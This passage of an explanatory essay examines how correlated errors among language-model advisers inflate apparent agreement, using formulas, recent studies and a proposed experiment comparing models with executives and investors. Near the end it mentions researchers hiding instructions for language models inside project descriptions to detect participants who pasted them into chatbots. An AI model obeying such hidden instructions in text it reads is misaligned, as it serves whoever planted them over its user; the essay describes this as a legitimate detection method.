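A strategic choice with only two options needs a different measure, because two advisers who are both wrong must give the same answer. Researchers can instead count how often both are wrong. If each adviser is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then

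chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose two advisers are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 4% of cases, and an answer they agree on is wrong 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, those figures rise to 12% and 14%. An agreed answer is still more reliable than one adviser's answer alone.

The formula also shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers used another method to read the judgements.

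On some questions, models rarely share mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models was never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems and was unanimously wrong on only six of 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers judged four of those six to be real mistakes. In one, all four models gave the energy released per mole when the correct answer was per gram. Agreement among these models was strong evidence that an answer was right, but solvers can check a maths problem much more thoroughly than a grocer can check a choice of strategy.

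Hard questions can make independent advisers look as if they share a blind spot. Suppose two models are each right 95% of the time on easy questions and 45% of the time on hard ones, with half the questions of each kind. Each is right 70% of the time overall, so a calculation that ignores difficulty would predict that they are both right or both wrong on 58% of questions. The real figure is about 71%, even if their errors on each kind of question are unrelated. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used, this time allowing for difficulty. Much of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

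This correction can go too far, because researchers usually identify hard questions by seeing which ones models get wrong. If every model wrongly tells discount grocers to differentiate, discount grocers will look like hard cases and the correction will hide the shared bias. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, but more of the correlation appeared when they added models from other companies. For strategy advice, human answers to the same cases could provide a similar comparison.

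### Count the independent opinions

If *n* advisers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they contain about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent advisers. Seven advisers whose errors correlate at 0.8 are therefore worth 7 ÷ 5.8, or about 1.2.

This matters most when everyone agrees. Suppose seven independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, and the two possible strategies start out equally likely to be right. If all seven recommend differentiation, the chance that they are right is

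0.6⁷ ÷ (0.6⁷ + 0.4⁷) = 94%

If six of them simply copied the seventh, it is 60%.

In Kohli's experiment, the nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together the models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. Unanimity was still a useful sign of accuracy, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any model dissented. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though this comparison favours people because the majority view of 100 people defined the right answer.

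Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But this larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok, which was right 93.3% of the time.

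Asking the same model again adds even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors in repeated answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Thirty answers from different models would have been worth about 1.65. Repetition can also create false confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined difficult science questions on which GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

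The result depends on *r*, which is easy to measure wrongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. But if half the answers were yes, the errors of two forecasters who picked probabilities at random would correlate at 0.75, because both errors include the same outcome. The 0.77 correlation is therefore poor evidence that the models think alike.

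Even if *r* is correct, the owners can't use it to work out how likely a unanimous answer is to be right. Hossain and colleagues found that when a small group of judges shared a weakness, the average correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

### Check the results

The most direct test is whether the advice worked. But an adviser who gives everyone the same fashionable answer can also pass this test, if that answer turns out to suit nearly everyone.

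Strategic decisions produce few results to check. Suppose an adviser is right in 18 of 30 decisions, or 60%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 18% of the time. With 60 right out of 100, the chance falls to about 3%, but few companies make 100 major strategic decisions under the same management. Researchers could combine decisions from many companies, but a recession might ruin most of the plans at once, and they would learn much less from 100 such results than from 100 independent ones.

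A company never sees the results of the plan it rejected. A plan that would have worked for one grocer alone may also fail because rival grocers followed the same advice.

Results can't show why advisers agreed, either. In the Kickstarter tournament, for example, simply preferring physical products to apps would have produced fairly accurate forecasts.

### The same problem with people

People can also act alike for different reasons that an observer can't tell apart. The economist Charles Manski called one version of this the *reflection problem*. Someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together, but doesn't know how mirrors work, can't tell which causes the other to move. Similarly, a researcher who sees grocers in the same town behave alike may not be able to tell whether they influence one another.

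Suppose that in towns where the average household earns $10,000 more, each grocer spends $200,000 more on fresh food. Two explanations fit these figures equally well:

- Each grocer responds only to its customers' income and adds $200,000.
- Each grocer adds $100,000 because of income, plus half of whatever the others add on average. If the others add $200,000, that makes $100,000 + $100,000 = $200,000.

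The first explanation involves no copying and the second involves a lot, but finding the same pattern in more towns would not help to choose between them.

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani and Sunil Sharma also distinguish *intentional herding*, in which investors deliberately copy others, from *spurious herding*, in which they make similar choices because they face similar circumstances and have similar information. If every grocer stops opening stores after interest rates rise, the herding may be spurious. Shoppers are affected by the sameness in either case.

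In the laboratory, researchers can tell homogenisation from genuine agreement by giving each trader a private signal that the researchers know. Outside the laboratory, they need an event that directly affects only one company. For example, if one grocer inherits a warehouse and expands its fresh food range, researchers can see whether its rivals do the same. Even if they do, the rivals might be defending their sales rather than copying.

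Spiro faced this problem when studying whether people had begun to copy language models. The study used 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those the models later gave, but they also moved towards the correct answers. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign of influence from the models. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to accept a chatbot's answer.

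### The same cases for models, executives and investors

The best way to test whether models' advice is more uniform than people's would be to give both groups the same cases. Researchers could invent 100 companies and write two versions of each. The accounts and customer interviews would clearly favour differentiation in one version and low costs in the other. Independent experts would check which strategy each version favoured before the experiment began.

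Each executive and investor would see only one version of a company, so they could not spot which fact had changed. The models would answer each version in a fresh conversation. Everyone would choose privately between the two strategies, described in plain words and listed in random order. Before showing these options, the researchers would ask for an open-ended answer.

The table shows one invented set of results that such an experiment might produce if members of a group answer independently once they have seen the facts.

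| Group | Says "differentiate" when it is right | Says "differentiate" when low costs are right | Correct answers | Agreement between two members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 95% | 90% | 52.5% | 86% |
| Executives | 75% | 45% | 65% | 57% |
| Investors | 80% | 20% | 80% | 68% |

Here the models agree most and are right least often, which would be strong evidence of homogenisation. The investors also agree more than the executives, but because they respond more to the facts. Even if the executives scored 95% and 90%, like the models, replacing them with models could add sameness across the economy, because the models might all get the same companies wrong, while the executives got different ones wrong. The researchers would have to compare the mistakes company by company to find out.

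They would also have to compare like with like. Fifty answers from GPT are not equivalent to answers from 50 executives, and an average of many answers should not be compared with one person's opinion. The number of companies would matter more than the number of answers. In the study of AI judges, treating every vote as separate evidence produced a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where counting each item once did not.

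A second set of cases should come from real companies whose results are still unknown, because invented companies can't show how well advisers handle real uncertainty. Csaszar and colleagues placed their Kickstarter forecasts in a public archive before the fundraising ended, so that nobody could change them later. They also hid instructions in the project descriptions for language models to use particular words, which helped catch participants who pasted the descriptions into a chatbot. Both precautions would be useful here.

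To measure copying, the researchers could let some participants revise their answers after seeing a respected adviser's recommendation, which would be wrong for half the companies. A participant who switched to the recommendation equally often whether it was right or wrong would be following the adviser without using the facts.

Executives might still behave differently in an experiment because their careers would not be at stake. The researchers could tell half of them that a panel of company directors would see their names, answers and results. If those executives moved towards the popular answer more than the anonymous ones did, concern for their reputations would be a likely cause.
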